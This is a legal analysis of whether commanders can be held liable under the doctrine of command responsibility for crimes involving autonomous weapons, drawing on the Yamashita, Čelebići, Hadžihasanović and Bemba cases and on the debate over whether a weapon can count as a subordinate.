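# Material Ability to Prevent Harm as a Test of Commanders' Liability for Autonomous Weapons

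## Autonomous weapons and commanders' liability for failing to prevent crimes

Command responsibility, also called superior responsibility, is a doctrine of international criminal law that makes a military commander or other superior liable for subordinates' crimes that the superior failed to prevent or punish. Courts developed it in cases about soldiers, militias and camp guards. Since 2013, when states began to discuss autonomous weapons at the United Nations, lawyers have disagreed about how far the doctrine applies when a weapon that selects its own targets causes the harm. Much of the disagreement is about the requirement that the superior had the material ability to prevent or punish the crime, which means actual power rather than formal rank or mere influence.

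### Autonomous weapons and the people who use them

States have never agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon system, but the working definitions differ little. The U.S. Department of Defense's directive on these weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), defines them as weapons that can select and attack targets on their own once someone has activated them. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, uses nearly the same definition. The operator is the person who activates the weapon, supervises it or can stop it, and is usually the commander's subordinate.

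Autonomous weapons differ from other weapons in that nobody picks out the individual target. People load a target profile in advance (a set of features that the weapon's sensors can recognise), and the weapon applies force when something in its surroundings fits the profile. The person who activates the weapon may therefore not know exactly what it will strike, or where, or when, as Bo and colleagues point out. The American directive uses the same distinction to separate autonomous weapons from ordinary guided ones. A missile that homes in on one particular formation of enemy tanks, chosen by an operator, is only semi-autonomous, however sophisticated its guidance. A missile sent out to find any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because no operator has chosen which tanks of that model it will hit.

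Lawyers usually sort weapons by what a human can still do once the weapon is running. Zamani's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* describes the three usual arrangements. With a human "in the loop", a person approves each use of lethal force. With a human "on the loop", or in a supervised system, the weapon attacks by itself while an operator watches and can stop an engagement. With a human "out of the loop", nobody has any input after activation. Zamani places all three on one spectrum of autonomous weapons, but the American definition excludes weapons that wait for a person to choose each target.

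The boundary between a supervised weapon and one that nobody can stop is less firm than the labels suggest, so a court can learn little from a weapon's category about what an operator could have done at a given moment. The U.S. Department of Defense defines a supervised system as one designed so that operators can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but operators may not be able to do so in practice. The department's directive exempts some supervised weapons from its most senior level of review, including those that defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks. In such attacks, many missiles may arrive together, leaving an operator very little time to judge each one. Operators can also lose control of a supervised weapon mid-mission if the enemy jams the radio link. Some autonomous weapons can work without a link from the start, which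 is part of their military appeal.

Decision-support systems, such as the targeting software that journalists have reported Israel using in Gaza, recommend targets to people, who then decide whether to attack. They are therefore not autonomous weapons, and a commander can still try to prevent a crime by intervening in the human decision.

### The law on failing to prevent crimes

Zamani traces the modern doctrine to the 1945 trial of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom a tribunal held liable for failing to prevent atrocities by his troops. The doctrine holds commanders liable for an omission, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) compares to killing someone by withholding food or proper care.

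Two articles of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions on the conduct of war, set out the duty. The first paragraph of *Article 86* (1977) obliges states to repress grave breaches that result from a failure to act. Under the second, a subordinate's breach does not absolve superiors of penal or disciplinary responsibility if they knew of it, or had information from which they should have inferred it, and did not take "all feasible measures within their power" to prevent or repress it. Article 87 requires states to make commanders prevent breaches by members of the armed forces under their command and by others under their control, suppress breaches where necessary, and report them. Commanders must also ensure that their troops know the rules, and must take the necessary steps to prevent a breach when they become aware that subordinates are about to commit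 one.

These provisions primarily bind states. Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, stresses that they differ from the statutes of the international criminal courts, which deal with individual guilt. The ICRC also regards the rule as customary law in both civil wars and wars between states. This matters because some states developing autonomous weapons, including the United States, have ratified neither Additional Protocol I nor the treaty that founded the International Criminal Court (ICC).

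That treaty, the *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court*, contains the most detailed version of the doctrine, in Article 28. Paragraph (a) makes military commanders, and people who effectively act as such, criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective command or authority and control if the crimes came about "as a result of" a failure to control those forces properly. The commander must also have known, or in the circumstances should have known, that the forces were committing or about to commit the crimes, and must have failed to take "all necessary and reasonable measures" within the commander's power to prevent or repress the crimes or to refer them to the authorities for investigation. Paragraph (b) is more lenient to other superiors, such as civilian officials. They are liable only if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly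 pointed to them, and if the crimes concerned activities within their effective responsibility and control.

From these texts lawyers extract a short list of elements:

1. *A superior and a subordinate.* The superior must have had effective control over whoever committed the crime. Courts define effective control as the material ability to prevent or punish it.
2. *Knowledge.* The superior knew of the crime or, under standards that vary from one text to another, ought to have known.
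3. *A failure to take necessary and reasonable measures.* The measures that count are those within the superior's actual power.
4. *Causation*, under Article 28. The crime must have resulted from the failure to exercise control. The Peace and Justice Initiative's *The Doctrine of Superior/Command Responsibility* reports some doubt among courts and scholars about whether the doctrine requires a causal link in general, but finds the wording of the Rome Statute clear.

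Superior responsibility depends on a crime by a subordinate, usually called the underlying crime. Spadaro describes the doctrine as derivative, meaning that if no subordinate committed or was about to commit a crime, the superior is not liable under it, however carelessly he or she behaved. This is a serious obstacle to liability for autonomous weapons, because a weapon may kill civilians through a malfunction that its operator neither wanted nor foresaw, in which case there may be no underlying crime.

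Command responsibility is separate from liability for ordering or committing a crime. Under Article 25 of the Rome Statute, a person is liable for committing a crime alone, jointly with others or through another person, and for ordering one that others carry out or attempt. Article 30 requires intent and knowledge unless the Statute provides otherwise. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon into a village to kill the villagers is a perpetrator, just as if the weapon had been a howitzer, whether or not anyone could have recalled it after launch. Command responsibility covers commanders who let a crime happen but did not want it, or cannot be proved to have wanted it. Spadaro notes that prosecutors have often fallen back on it when they could not tie a leader directly to the crimes. Article 28 applies "in addition to other grounds", so it does not narrow liability for ordering or committing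 a crime.

### Authority without the power to stop the weapon

A commander with authority over human troops usually also has the power to control them. A colonel who orders a platoon to cease fire can expect it to do so, and if it does not, the disobedience is evidence about how much control the colonel had. Bo and colleagues observe that commanders control people through institutions and organisation, whereas control over an autonomous weapon might depend on its design and programming, and on how far the commander can correct its instructions, supervise it and override it. Whether control over the weapon itself can ever satisfy the legal test is disputed. When a commander orders such a weapon to stop, rank secures only the operator's obedience. The order must then pass through a control panel and a radio link to software that someone has built to accept it.

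Suppose an operator launches a weapon that searches for trucks within a set area, and deliberately draws the area over a road he knows refugees are using. His commander finds out eight minutes later. She has full legal authority over him and the unit's equipment, and she orders him to abort. If the weapon has an abort function and the link is up, the refugees may live. If the enemy is jamming the link, the manufacturer never provided an abort function, or the weapon has already struck, her order has no effect. In those cases there is a human subordinate, an underlying crime and a commander who knows of it, but she has no means of stopping the attack. She can still punish the operator or report him, and because the duty to punish is separate from the duty to prevent, she could be liable if she did neither.

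These obstacles are plausible. The U.S. Department of Defense lists jamming, communications degradation, software errors, cyber-attacks and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the causes of failure that its developers must plan for. The number of weapons can also be an obstacle. Spadaro cites research on swarms, which are groups of weapons that coordinate among themselves. According to this research, an operator cannot steer the swarm as a whole and can only change how its members respond to one another and to their surroundings.

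An hour before the launch in this example, the commander could have kept the weapon on the ground, restricted where anyone could use it, or required a second officer to approve the search area. Months earlier, someone could have tested whether the abort function worked under jamming. Whether a commander "could have prevented" the crime therefore depends on which measure is meant and when it would have been taken. Whether she had reason to take any of these measures before she knew what the operator intended is a separate question about her knowledge.

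Three preventive measures come up most often. A commander can refuse deployment or limit it by place, time or target. A commander can also order an override, a human command that stops, redirects or deactivates the weapon after activation. The third measure is to require verification, which checks that the system meets its specification, and validation, which checks that it does what its users need in real conditions. These measures apply at different stages of a weapon's life, and different people often control them. A company commander can usually decline to launch but seldom has access to a test range or influence over the software, while a procurement official may have both but be far from the attack.

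The factual question for each measure is whether it could really have worked on that system, in those conditions and in the time available. "Technical plausibility" is a convenient name for this question, but the phrase has no legal standing of its own and does not appear in Articles 86 and 87 or in Article 28. A judge would have to consider the engineering evidence under the terms those articles use, chiefly "feasible" and "necessary and reasonable", both of which the treaties tie to what was within the superior's power.

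The material-ability limit can help either side. A defendant may show that no override could have reached the weapon in time, and a prosecutor may reply that the defendant knew this beforehand and could have refused the launch. If one measure was impossible, the others still have to be considered. But the law does not require every measure that would have worked. Keeping all weapons in storage would prevent every crime committed with them, and the treaties do not demand that.

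### Whether a court has applied the test

No court appears to have applied the test of material ability to an autonomous weapon. Spadaro argues from judgments about human forces, chiefly the ICC's case against the Congolese commander Jean-Pierre Bemba, and Zamani relies on trials of human commanders. Neither cites a ruling on an autonomous weapon, which is fair evidence that no prominent international judgment existed when they wrote. It is weaker evidence about national courts and courts martial, because their decisions can go unnoticed abroad.

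No new treaty rules settle the question either. In November 2026 a review conference in Geneva of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which states have held most of their talks on autonomous weapons, ended without a mandate to negotiate. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and states settled for a promise to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status they left open. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to Russian and American opposition. A court hearing such a case now would have to decide it under the existing texts, with precedents that all concern commanders who failed to stop groups of people.

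## What courts mean by material ability

The test took its present form in 1998, in a case about a prison camp in Bosnia. The question of whether a commander is liable for crimes he could not prevent is older. It had already divided the United States Supreme Court in the case of General Yamashita, who claimed that he had lost touch with many of his troops before they committed their worst crimes.

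### Yamashita and the broken chain of command

Yamashita took command of the Japanese army in the Philippines in October 1944, less than two weeks before American forces landed there. In the campaign that followed, Japanese soldiers and sailors killed many thousands of civilians and prisoners, above all in Manila. After the surrender, an American military commission tried Yamashita for failing to control these men. The charge did not allege that he had ordered the killings. He said he had not known of the killings and could not have stopped them, because he had retreated into the mountains, his communications had largely failed, and the sailors who did much of the killing in Manila answered to the navy for most purposes. The commission convicted him in December 1945 and sentenced him to death.

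The Supreme Court let Yamashita's sentence stand two months later. *Why Criminal Culpability Should Follow the Critical Path* (Newton and Kuhlman, 2010) quotes the majority's premise that the law of war relies on commanders who are "to some extent responsible for their subordinates". The majority described a duty to take measures that were within the commander's power and appropriate in the circumstances, so ability limited the rule from the beginning. But the justices left the evidence to the commission and did not ask what Yamashita could in fact have done.

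Two justices dissented. Wiley Rutledge wrote mostly about the unfairness of the trial, while Frank Murphy attacked the charge. Murphy pointed out that American forces had set out to destroy Yamashita's communications and his control over his troops, and had succeeded. American prosecutors then charged him with the loss of control that those attacks had caused.

The commission found that Yamashita had failed to provide the effective control that the circumstances required. Its short opinion did not identify the orders he could still have sent or the units that would have received them. Lawyers can therefore read the case to mean either that the commission held a powerless commander liable or that it did not believe he was powerless. Later courts have taken a position much closer to Murphy's.

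### Actual power at the Čelebići camp

Čelebići was a camp in central Bosnia where Bosnian Muslim and Bosnian Croat forces held Serb prisoners in 1992. Guards there killed, tortured and raped detainees. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), which the United Nations Security Council had set up in 1993, tried four men for these crimes and gave judgment in November 1998.

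Command in the region was improvised and its paperwork incomplete, so the trial judges could not rely on formal rank to decide who was responsible for the guards. They asked who had effective control over the guards, in the sense of material ability. They convicted Zdravko Mucić as the camp's commander based on what he did there and how others treated him, without requiring a letter of appointment. They acquitted Zejnil Delalić, a prominent local organiser who later commanded a military formation in the area, because prosecutors had not proved that he had authority over the camp and its guards. They convicted Hazim Delić, the deputy commander, of crimes he had committed himself, but did not find that he was the guards' superior.

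On appeal in 2001, the prosecutors argued that substantial influence over the perpetrators should be enough. The appeals judges disagreed, holding that a respected figure who influences soldiers is not their superior if he has no power to stop or punish them. Newton and Kuhlman quote a later ICTY judgment that applies the same reasoning to rank. An officer with formal authority is not liable as a superior if he lacks effective control, and a person who has effective control may be liable even without a commission.

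The Čelebići trial judges considered ability in deciding both who was a superior and what a superior must do. They held that international law cannot oblige anyone to do the impossible, so a superior answers only for failing to take measures within his or her "material possibility". Lacking the legal authority to take a measure is no defence if the commander could have taken it in practice, for example by locking up a violent guard when the regulations gave that power to someone else.

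The 1998 definition required the ability to prevent *and* punish crimes, but judges in later cases have required only the ability to prevent *or* punish them. Under the later wording, a commander who could not stop a crime may still have been the perpetrator's superior if he could have punished the perpetrator afterwards.

### Fighting alongside the El Mujahedin detachment

The ICTY discussed lack of control most fully in the case of Enver Hadžihasanović, who commanded the 3rd Corps of the Bosnian government's army in 1993. Foreign Muslim volunteers had been fighting beside his troops since 1992. On 13 August 1993 the army formally organised them, together with some local men, as the El Mujahedin detachment. On 19 October members of the detachment abducted five Croat and Serb civilians, and two days later one of the five, Dragan Popović, was killed in their custody.

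The trial judges held that Hadžihasanović had effective control over the detachment and should have used force to free the captives. The ICTY (2008) reversed the resulting convictions on appeal. The appeal judges examined each piece of evidence of control, and their reasons show that the test requires much more than cooperation.

The judges first considered three orders in which the 3rd Corps placed the detachment under other formations. The detachment refused the order of 28 August. It carried out the order of 4 December, but by then Hadžihasanović had left his post. That left the order of 6 September, which the detachment carried out. The judges regarded this order as an attempt to exercise control and thought it could not by itself prove that the attempt had succeeded.

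The evidence that the corps controlled the detachment in battle was mixed. The detachment fought within a framework set by the 3rd Corps and one of its operational groups, and in October its representatives said they needed an order from the corps before they could join a different group. But its members reserved the right to decide whether to fight, and the army had to send negotiators to find out if they would. Sometimes they left the battlefield without reporting what had happened. One brigade commander testified that they had acted independently of the plan during an attack, on a day when his brigade had 16 dead and 78 wounded. The trial judges had also stressed that the corps benefited from the detachment and accepted its special position, but the appeals judges did not think that benefiting from a group's fighting amounted to controlling it.

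The trial judges had also reasoned that no other authority controlled the detachment. The appeals judges doubted that this was relevant even if it was true, since effective control "cannot be established by process of elimination", and a group may be under no one's control. A court in Travnik had once tried a member of the detachment, but this did not help the prosecution either, because nobody had shown that Hadžihasanović or his corps had anything to do with bringing the case.

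The abductions were the strongest evidence against control. The detachment seized six civilians on 15 October although a senior corps officer had explicitly warned it not to. When the army threatened to attack, the detachment abducted five more. It ignored an order to release them and turned away a representative of the Red Cross. It also held an army soldier for drinking alcohol, and his brigade got him back only by sending a threat through the mufti of Travnik. The corps could have freed the civilians only by storming a camp whose occupants had automatic rifles and rocket launchers.

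The appeals judges accepted that a commander may sometimes have to use force against his own subordinates, and that doing so can be a sign of control. Another Bosnian corps commander had attacked some of his own men late in 1993. But the operation that the trial judges expected of Hadžihasanović resembled a raid to free hostages from an enemy, and the appeals judges described his relationship with the detachment as "quite close to overt hostility".

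The same judgment upheld his liability for other troops, members of the 7th Brigade who had beaten prisoners at the Zenica Music School. He had relied on an inadequate internal inquiry and failed to deal properly with the beatings. Effective control therefore depends on the particular commander and the particular group of perpetrators, so a general can have it over one brigade but not over the unit fighting next to it.

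### The signs of control in Bemba

Jean-Pierre Bemba led the Movement for the Liberation of the Congo (MLC), a rebel movement with its own army. In October 2002 he sent troops into the neighbouring Central African Republic to help its president, Ange-Félix Patassé, put down a rebellion. Some of them murdered, raped and pillaged. A trial chamber of the ICC convicted Bemba in March 2016, the court's first conviction under Article 28. Drawing on earlier judgments, it listed ten signs that a commander may have effective control:

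1. his official position in the military structure and the tasks he actually carried out;
2. his power to issue orders, including orders to fight;
3. his capacity to secure obedience, and whether the troops did obey;
4. his capacity to place units under a different commander or change the command structure;
5. his power to promote, replace, remove or discipline members of the force and to start investigations;
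6. his authority to send troops to the fighting and to withdraw them at any moment;
7. his independent access to, and control over, the means of waging war, such as weapons and communications equipment;
8. his control over finances;
9. his capacity to represent the force in negotiations or in dealings with outsiders;
10. whether he represented the ideology of the movement and had a public profile, through appearances and statements.

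The chamber also named signs that a commander lacks control: another authority has exclusive power over the troops, the troops disregard or fail to comply with the commander's orders, or the chain of command is weak or malfunctioning. Taken together with the Hadžihasanović appeal, this means that proof of another authority's exclusive power counts against control, but proof that nobody else had such power does little to establish it.

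Newton and Kuhlman quote the ICTY's view that indicators like these ten signs are "more a matter of evidence than of substantive law", so they should not be treated as a checklist. Prosecutors must prove the ability to prevent or punish, and a sign matters only so far as it bears on that ability. Several of the signs suit the political head of an armed movement but would help little in judging a battalion commander in a regular army, who does not control finances or conduct negotiations. Most of the ten also assume human subordinates, so it is disputed whether they could ever describe a commander's control over a machine.

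Newton and Kuhlman, writing before the Bemba trial ended, thought the whole test depended on an outdated picture of hierarchical armies. They feared that a warlord could escape liability by keeping his organisation loose. They proposed that commanders who field a fighting force without proper means of making it respect the laws of war should assume the risk of punishment for its crimes. The Bemba list meets part of their concern, because money, ideology and public standing can be evidence of power that no organisation chart records. But it does not adopt their theory, and a leader with no actual power over his fighters still falls outside the doctrine, even if he is to blame for organising them so badly.

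The trial judges had ample evidence of Bemba's power. They found that he had the final say in the MLC, controlled its funding, could set up inquiries and courts martial, held the main disciplinary authority over the troops abroad, and eventually gave the order that brought them home.

### How much a commander must do

In June 2018 the ICC (2018) acquitted Bemba on appeal by three votes to two. Bemba had challenged the finding that he had effective control, but the majority did not overturn it. They acquitted him because they thought the trial judges had erred on a different element, the failure to take all necessary and reasonable measures.

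Bemba set up an inquiry, which led to a court martial of seven soldiers for pillaging. He spoke to his troops, met the United Nations representative and President Patassé, and later sent two more missions to look into allegations. He also wrote to the United Nations representative and to a human rights organisation, offering to cooperate. The trial judges thought all this grossly inadequate. The inquiry had not pursued reports of rape, and the seven soldiers stood trial only over minor goods and small sums of money. One of the later missions looked only at pillaging in a single town. The judges listed what else he could have done: train and supervise the troops properly, investigate in earnest, issue clearer orders, move units away from civilians, dismiss offenders, and share information with the local authorities. He could also have withdrawn the force, which he considered in November 2002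 but did not do until the following March.

The majority accepted the starting point from Čelebići that a commander is not to blame for failing to do what he had no power to do. They then limited what he must do even when he has the power. Article 28 does not require a commander to use "every single conceivable measure within his or her arsenal", regardless of proportionality and feasibility. Judges must consider the operational realities he faced at the time, which crimes he knew or should have known about, and when. A commander may weigh costs and benefits, including a measure's effect on current or planned operations. He may choose the least disruptive measure if he can reasonably expect it to prevent or repress the crimes.

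The majority also warned against hindsight. After a crime, it is easy to list measures that might have stopped it, but such a list does not show that the commander acted unreasonably. The trial judges had to identify what he should have done *in concreto*, meaning in the actual circumstances. The standard is what a reasonably diligent commander would have done in a comparable position.

Bemba's distance from his troops mattered a good deal to the result. The majority called him a remote commander, with troops in a foreign country. One witness had said that investigators there depended on the local authorities for access, movement and contact with civilians, and needed local colleagues to help with addresses and language. The majority conceded that these difficulties had not wholly prevented Bemba from investigating, but faulted the trial judges for treating his powers as if the difficulties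 did not reduce them. Partial inability therefore counts too, because a measure may be possible and yet so hard to carry out from far away that a commander does not act unreasonably by doing less.

The majority also found that the trial judges had given too much weight to Bemba's wish to protect the MLC's reputation. A commander can have that motive and still make a real effort to stop crimes, though he must act in good faith. The judges had ignored Bemba's claim that he had written to the country's prime minister asking for an international inquiry. They had also blamed him for failings in inquiries he did not run, without establishing that the failings were serious, that he knew of them, and that he had both the practical means and the authority to correct them.

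The majority removed acts it considered outside the charges, and that left one murder, the rape of 20 people and five acts of pillaging. A further problem was that the trial judges had assessed Bemba's response against a much wider set of crimes, whose number they never estimated. The majority observed that measures too weak for five hundred crimes might be adequate for twenty.

Judges Sanji Monageng and Piotr Hofmański would have upheld the conviction. In a joint opinion that the ICC (2018) published with the judgment, they rejected the majority's narrowing of the charges and its assessment of the measures. They also objected to how the majority reviewed the facts. Appeal judges had usually deferred to a trial chamber unless no reasonable chamber could have reached its finding. The ICC's *Non-Authoritative Summary of Appeal Judgment* (2018) describes a stricter approach, which requires findings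 made beyond reasonable doubt to be "clear and unassailable".

The trial record gives the dissenters a strong case on the facts. Bemba sent two missions into the country at the height of the fighting, so distance had not stopped him from acting. He had the main disciplinary power over the troops and could bring them home, as he eventually did. The difficulties of a foreign investigation do not easily explain why an inquiry already under way did not pursue reports of rape. A later court could accept what the majority wrote about hindsight and feasibility and still think that Bemba should have lost. ICC judges may follow the court's earlier decisions but are not bound to, and a bare majority is weaker authority than a larger one. Even so, defence lawyers in any case about an autonomous weapon will surely rely on this judgment.

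### The two jobs of the test

Hadžihasanović and Bemba both benefited from limits on their power, but in different ways. The ICTY called material ability "a minimum requirement" for recognising a superior-subordinate relationship, so the limits on Hadžihasanović's power bore on whether he was the detachment's superior at all. In Bemba's case, the limits affected how much he had to do as a superior. The ICC tied the scope of the duty to the commander's material ability, and then reduced the duty further to what was reasonable.

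In a variation on the earlier example, the operator who aimed a weapon at a road that refugees were using immediately obeys his commander's order to abort, but jamming keeps the command from reaching the weapon. The commander is plainly his superior, because he obeys her and she can punish him.

Yet if she had no earlier warning and no other way to stop the weapon, she did not fail to take a necessary and reasonable measure to prevent the attack. If the link was working but she gave the order only after the weapon had struck, her relationship with the operator is the same, but she may be liable because she had a measure available that could have worked and did not take it in time.

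The prosecutors in Hadžihasanović argued for a separation of this kind. They said that a commander with stable control over his troops does not lose it just because he has no suitable measure in one situation. The appeals judges did not rule on this general proposition, but their reasoning was compatible with it. They discussed what the hostage crisis revealed about the relationship "regardless of whether the use of force was materially feasible or advisable".

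The two questions share evidence. If troops repeatedly refuse orders, this shows that particular measures failed and, eventually, that the commander was not really in charge. A failed radio link is not a sign of disobedience, and the operator in the example did what he was told. A long breakdown in communications could still matter to the command relationship, as it might have in Yamashita's case, if for months a general can neither reach his units nor learn what they are doing and has no prospect of punishing anyone.

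Technical plausibility therefore matters mainly to the question of what measures the commander could have taken. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, accept that the ordinary doctrine applies when soldiers commit war crimes with an autonomous weapon and their commander fails to prevent or repress the crimes. The perpetrator is then a person, and whether the weapon has an abort function is irrelevant to whether that person is the commander's subordinate, though highly relevant to what the commander could have done after the launch. If a court accepted Buchan and Tsagourias's further argument that the weapon itself can be a subordinate, engineering evidence would also help to decide whether there was a superior at all.

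Under the Bemba appeal, an engineer's opinion that an override was possible in principle would prove little. Even proof that the override would have reached the weapon in time would not be enough, because the court would also have to consider its other consequences. Switching off a ship's defences during a missile attack might prevent an unlawful strike on a nearby fishing boat but get the ship's crew killed. The commander may take that risk into account, but she may not choose a less disruptive step that she has no reason to think will work.

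### Who must prove it

The prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the accused had effective control, and a senior post does not shift that burden. In Hadžihasanović, the trial judges wrote that the accused's formal authority over the detachment created a presumption of control that evidence could rebut. On appeal, the ICTY held that this statement, taken alone, would have been an error of law, but that it did not affect the result because the trial judges had also looked for positive proof of control.

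The prosecution also has to prove that the commander failed to take measures. The ICC held that an accused commander does not have to show that he did enough. The trial judges must explain which specific measures were available to him and why a reasonably diligent commander would have taken them. The majority noted that abstract suggestions of what he could have done are unfair partly because they are so difficult to disprove.

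Prosecutors must tell the accused in advance which facts they rely on. The trial judges had faulted Bemba for not moving his units away from civilians, but the charges had never listed this as a measure he should have taken. On appeal, he said he would have argued that moving them was not feasible or risked deaths from friendly fire. The majority held that the trial judges should not have relied on his failure to move them. In a case about an autonomous weapon, a charge that the commander "failed to maintain control of the system" would be open to the same objection. Prosecutors would do better to allege that she should have sent an abort command before a stated time, or kept the weapon out of a named district.

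The accused will often be the one who raises the technical obstacle. The majority in Bemba required "clear and convincing reasons" for rejecting a factual claim that the prosecution had left unchallenged at trial, so judges cannot simply ignore a commander's undisputed statement that the link was down. To contest such a statement, a prosecutor will need the weapon's logs, a record of the radio conditions and someone who can interpret both. The armed forces or the manufacturer will hold much of this material.

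## Whether a weapon can count as a subordinate

If a weapon could be a subordinate, a commander might be liable for its attacks even when every person who had handled it was innocent. In *Mind the Gap* (2015), an early study of accountability for "killer robots", Human Rights Watch suggested that such machines might trigger command responsibility because they resemble soldiers in some respects, but it still expected commanders to escape liability in most cases. Buchan and Tsagourias later developed the idea into a detailed legal argument, and Spadaro has disputed almost every step of it.

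### The argument from command and control

Buchan and Tsagourias begin with a gap in direct liability. If a weapon picks its own targets in a complex and changing environment, the commander who launches it may have neither intended nor known that it would kill civilians. They turn to command responsibility to cover that case.

They write about cyber weapons, and their main example is Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. The plant's network was not connected to the internet, so the people who released the worm could not communicate with it afterwards. Little in the argument depends on the weapon being software, and Spadaro answers it as a claim about autonomous weapons in general.

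Buchan and Tsagourias concede that the doctrine grew out of relations between human beings, but they claim that the relation between a commander and an autonomous weapon "resembles and replicates" the one between a commander and a soldier. On their account, a soldier is a subordinate because he works inside a system of command and control, made up of people, equipment, procedures and legal authority, through which a commander plans operations, gives orders, monitors the results and corrects mistakes. A soldier makes his own decisions within the limits this system sets, and so does an autonomous weapon. Commanders control soldiers through personal and institutional means and weapons through technical ones, but Buchan and Tsagourias do not think this difference is decisive.

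They then conclude that most of the signs of control from the Bemba trial fit autonomous weapons. A commander can give a weapon instructions, modify them, limit its targets and area, monitor what it does, replace it or withdraw it. Whether these powers amount to effective control depends on the weapon. The case for control is good if the software confines attacks to listed targets on certain networks for a limited period, and the commander can follow events in real time and abort. It is much weaker if the weapon chooses and attacks targets faster than anyone can follow, or operates in a closed network as Stuxnet did.

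So the analogy would not make commanders liable for everything their weapons do. A prosecutor would still have to prove material ability, which would be hardest with the most autonomous weapons. Buchan and Tsagourias most need the argument for these same weapons, because direct liability is most likely to fail there.

### Rogue weapons and disobedient soldiers

Judges treat soldiers' disobedience as evidence that their commander lacked control, as they did with the El Mujahedin detachment. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that not every malfunction of a weapon should count as such evidence. In their view, a weapon that departs from its instructions has processed the information differently from what the commander expected, rather than refused to obey, and is still executing the order within her system of command. The same is true of a weapon that attacks a target of the type she authorised, even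 if nobody specified that target, although a court might then ask how much control she really had.

They make an exception for what they call a rogue weapon, which acts on its own initiative towards a goal outside the framework of command. The commander has no effective control over it and therefore no command responsibility for what it does.

The distinction between carrying out an order badly and pursuing a different goal is difficult to apply to software. Suppose a weapon is ordered to attack military trucks, learns in the field that large vehicles on a certain road usually belong to the enemy, and then attacks a bus. One engineer could call this a faulty execution of the order, and another could call it the pursuit of a goal that nobody had set. Both would be describing the same program, and the commander's liability should not depend on which description a judge prefers. The difference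 is easier to see in a soldier, who can understand an order and decide to defy it. For a weapon, it would be more useful to ask whether the commander could have noticed the change in how it chose targets and stopped the attack.

Awkwardly, the exception would also protect commanders most when weapons depart most seriously from their instructions. In Hadžihasanović, the detachment's defiance similarly helped to clear the general, but the men who abducted and killed the civilians remained liable themselves. Nobody can prosecute a weapon, so when one departs from its instructions, no one would be liable unless someone committed a crime in building or launching it.

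### Control over a tool and control over people

Spadaro's most basic objection is that Buchan and Tsagourias have described the control that people have over any weapon. Armies also withdraw, replace and restrict howitzers, without treating them as subordinates. Spadaro argues that control over a tool differs in kind from control over individuals, and that only control over individuals can create the hierarchy that the doctrine presupposes.

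Buchan and Tsagourias could reply that an autonomous weapon, unlike a howitzer, chooses what to hit. That difference is real, but relying on it changes their argument. Commanders can also direct, limit and withdraw a howitzer, so those powers would no longer be what makes a weapon a subordinate. Its independence would have to make it one, but independence can weaken the commander's control.

Spadaro adds that commanders are supposed to train their soldiers in the law and build a culture in which they respect it. Crootof (2018), an article on misleading analogies for autonomous weapons, points out that such training relies on a recruit's existing common sense, some flexibility in applying general rules, and the basic morality that people acquire by growing up in a society. Engineers can improve a weapon's data and code, but that is different from teaching a recruit. Delegation also works differently,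 because a weapon cannot take over any part of a commander's responsibility. When a colonel delegates authority to a lieutenant, the lieutenant becomes answerable for how he uses it, while the colonel keeps a duty to oversee him.

The treaty language supports Spadaro's position. Article 87 of Additional Protocol I refers to members of the armed forces and "other persons" under a commander's control, and the Rome Statute refers to "forces" and "subordinates". Spadaro follows commentators who read "forces" as organised armed forces, groups and units. The American military's law of war manual, which she quotes, states that the rules on attacks bind persons and that an inanimate object could not assume an obligation. In 2019 the United Nations group of governmental experts on these weapons also warned against anthropomorphising them. Spadaro cites a study in which even staff of the Dutch Ministry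 of Defence attributed more agency to an autonomous weapon than to a drone with a human operator, but she rightly does not treat such impressions as evidence of legal status. Zamani cites her with approval on the difficulty of finding a superior-subordinate relationship between a commander and an autonomous weapon.

In Just Security, Crootof looks to animals for a better comparison, mentioning the dogs that soldiers in the Second World War trained to carry explosives under enemy tanks. Such a dog acts independently, and training can change its behaviour, but it cannot learn the law of armed conflict or form criminal intent. The comparison is apt, but it does not help a court much because there is hardly any written law on animal combatants.

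### Punishment and the meaning of "repress"

Spadaro argues that a commander and a weapon do not have a superior-subordinate relationship. A superior must be able to repress crimes and refer them to the authorities, she says, but nobody can punish a machine or refer it to a prosecutor.

Buchan and Tsagourias rely on the word "repress". The judges in the Bemba trial gave it several meanings, including "restrain" and "keep or hold back", and people can restrain a machine. After an unlawful attack, the commander should have the defect patched or refer the weapon to programmers or the military's cyber command for reassessment. If nobody can correct the fault at once, she should take the weapon out of use.

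Their reading works reasonably well during an attack, when holding a weapon back is a natural way to repress what it is doing. It is less convincing afterwards, because repairing the weapon only prevents future attacks, which turns the duty to repress into a second duty to prevent. The reading also depends on the wording of the Rome Statute. The statutes of the tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda required superiors "to punish the perpetrators", which a software update does not do. Sending a weapon to a laboratory also does not amount to submitting a matter for investigation and prosecution.

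The definition of effective control gives Buchan and Tsagourias a better answer. Judges since Čelebići have required only the ability to prevent *or* punish, and the Bemba trial judges likewise put "or" between preventing, repressing and referring. A commander who can stop a weapon but cannot punish it seems to meet that wording. Spadaro's conclusion that a lack of punishing power rules out a superior-subordinate relationship is therefore too hasty if it rests only on the definition.

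Spadaro's objection is stronger as a claim about the kind of relationship the judges were defining. A militia leader may lack the power to punish a particular fighter, but someone else could try that fighter, whereas no court or commander can try a weapon. Spadaro accepts that the law might one day give machines legal personality, as it has corporations. But fining a company or revoking its licence affects the people who own and manage it. She doubts that reprogramming or switching off a weapon would serve any of the usual purposes of punishment, such as retribution or deterrence.

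### An attack without a guilty mind

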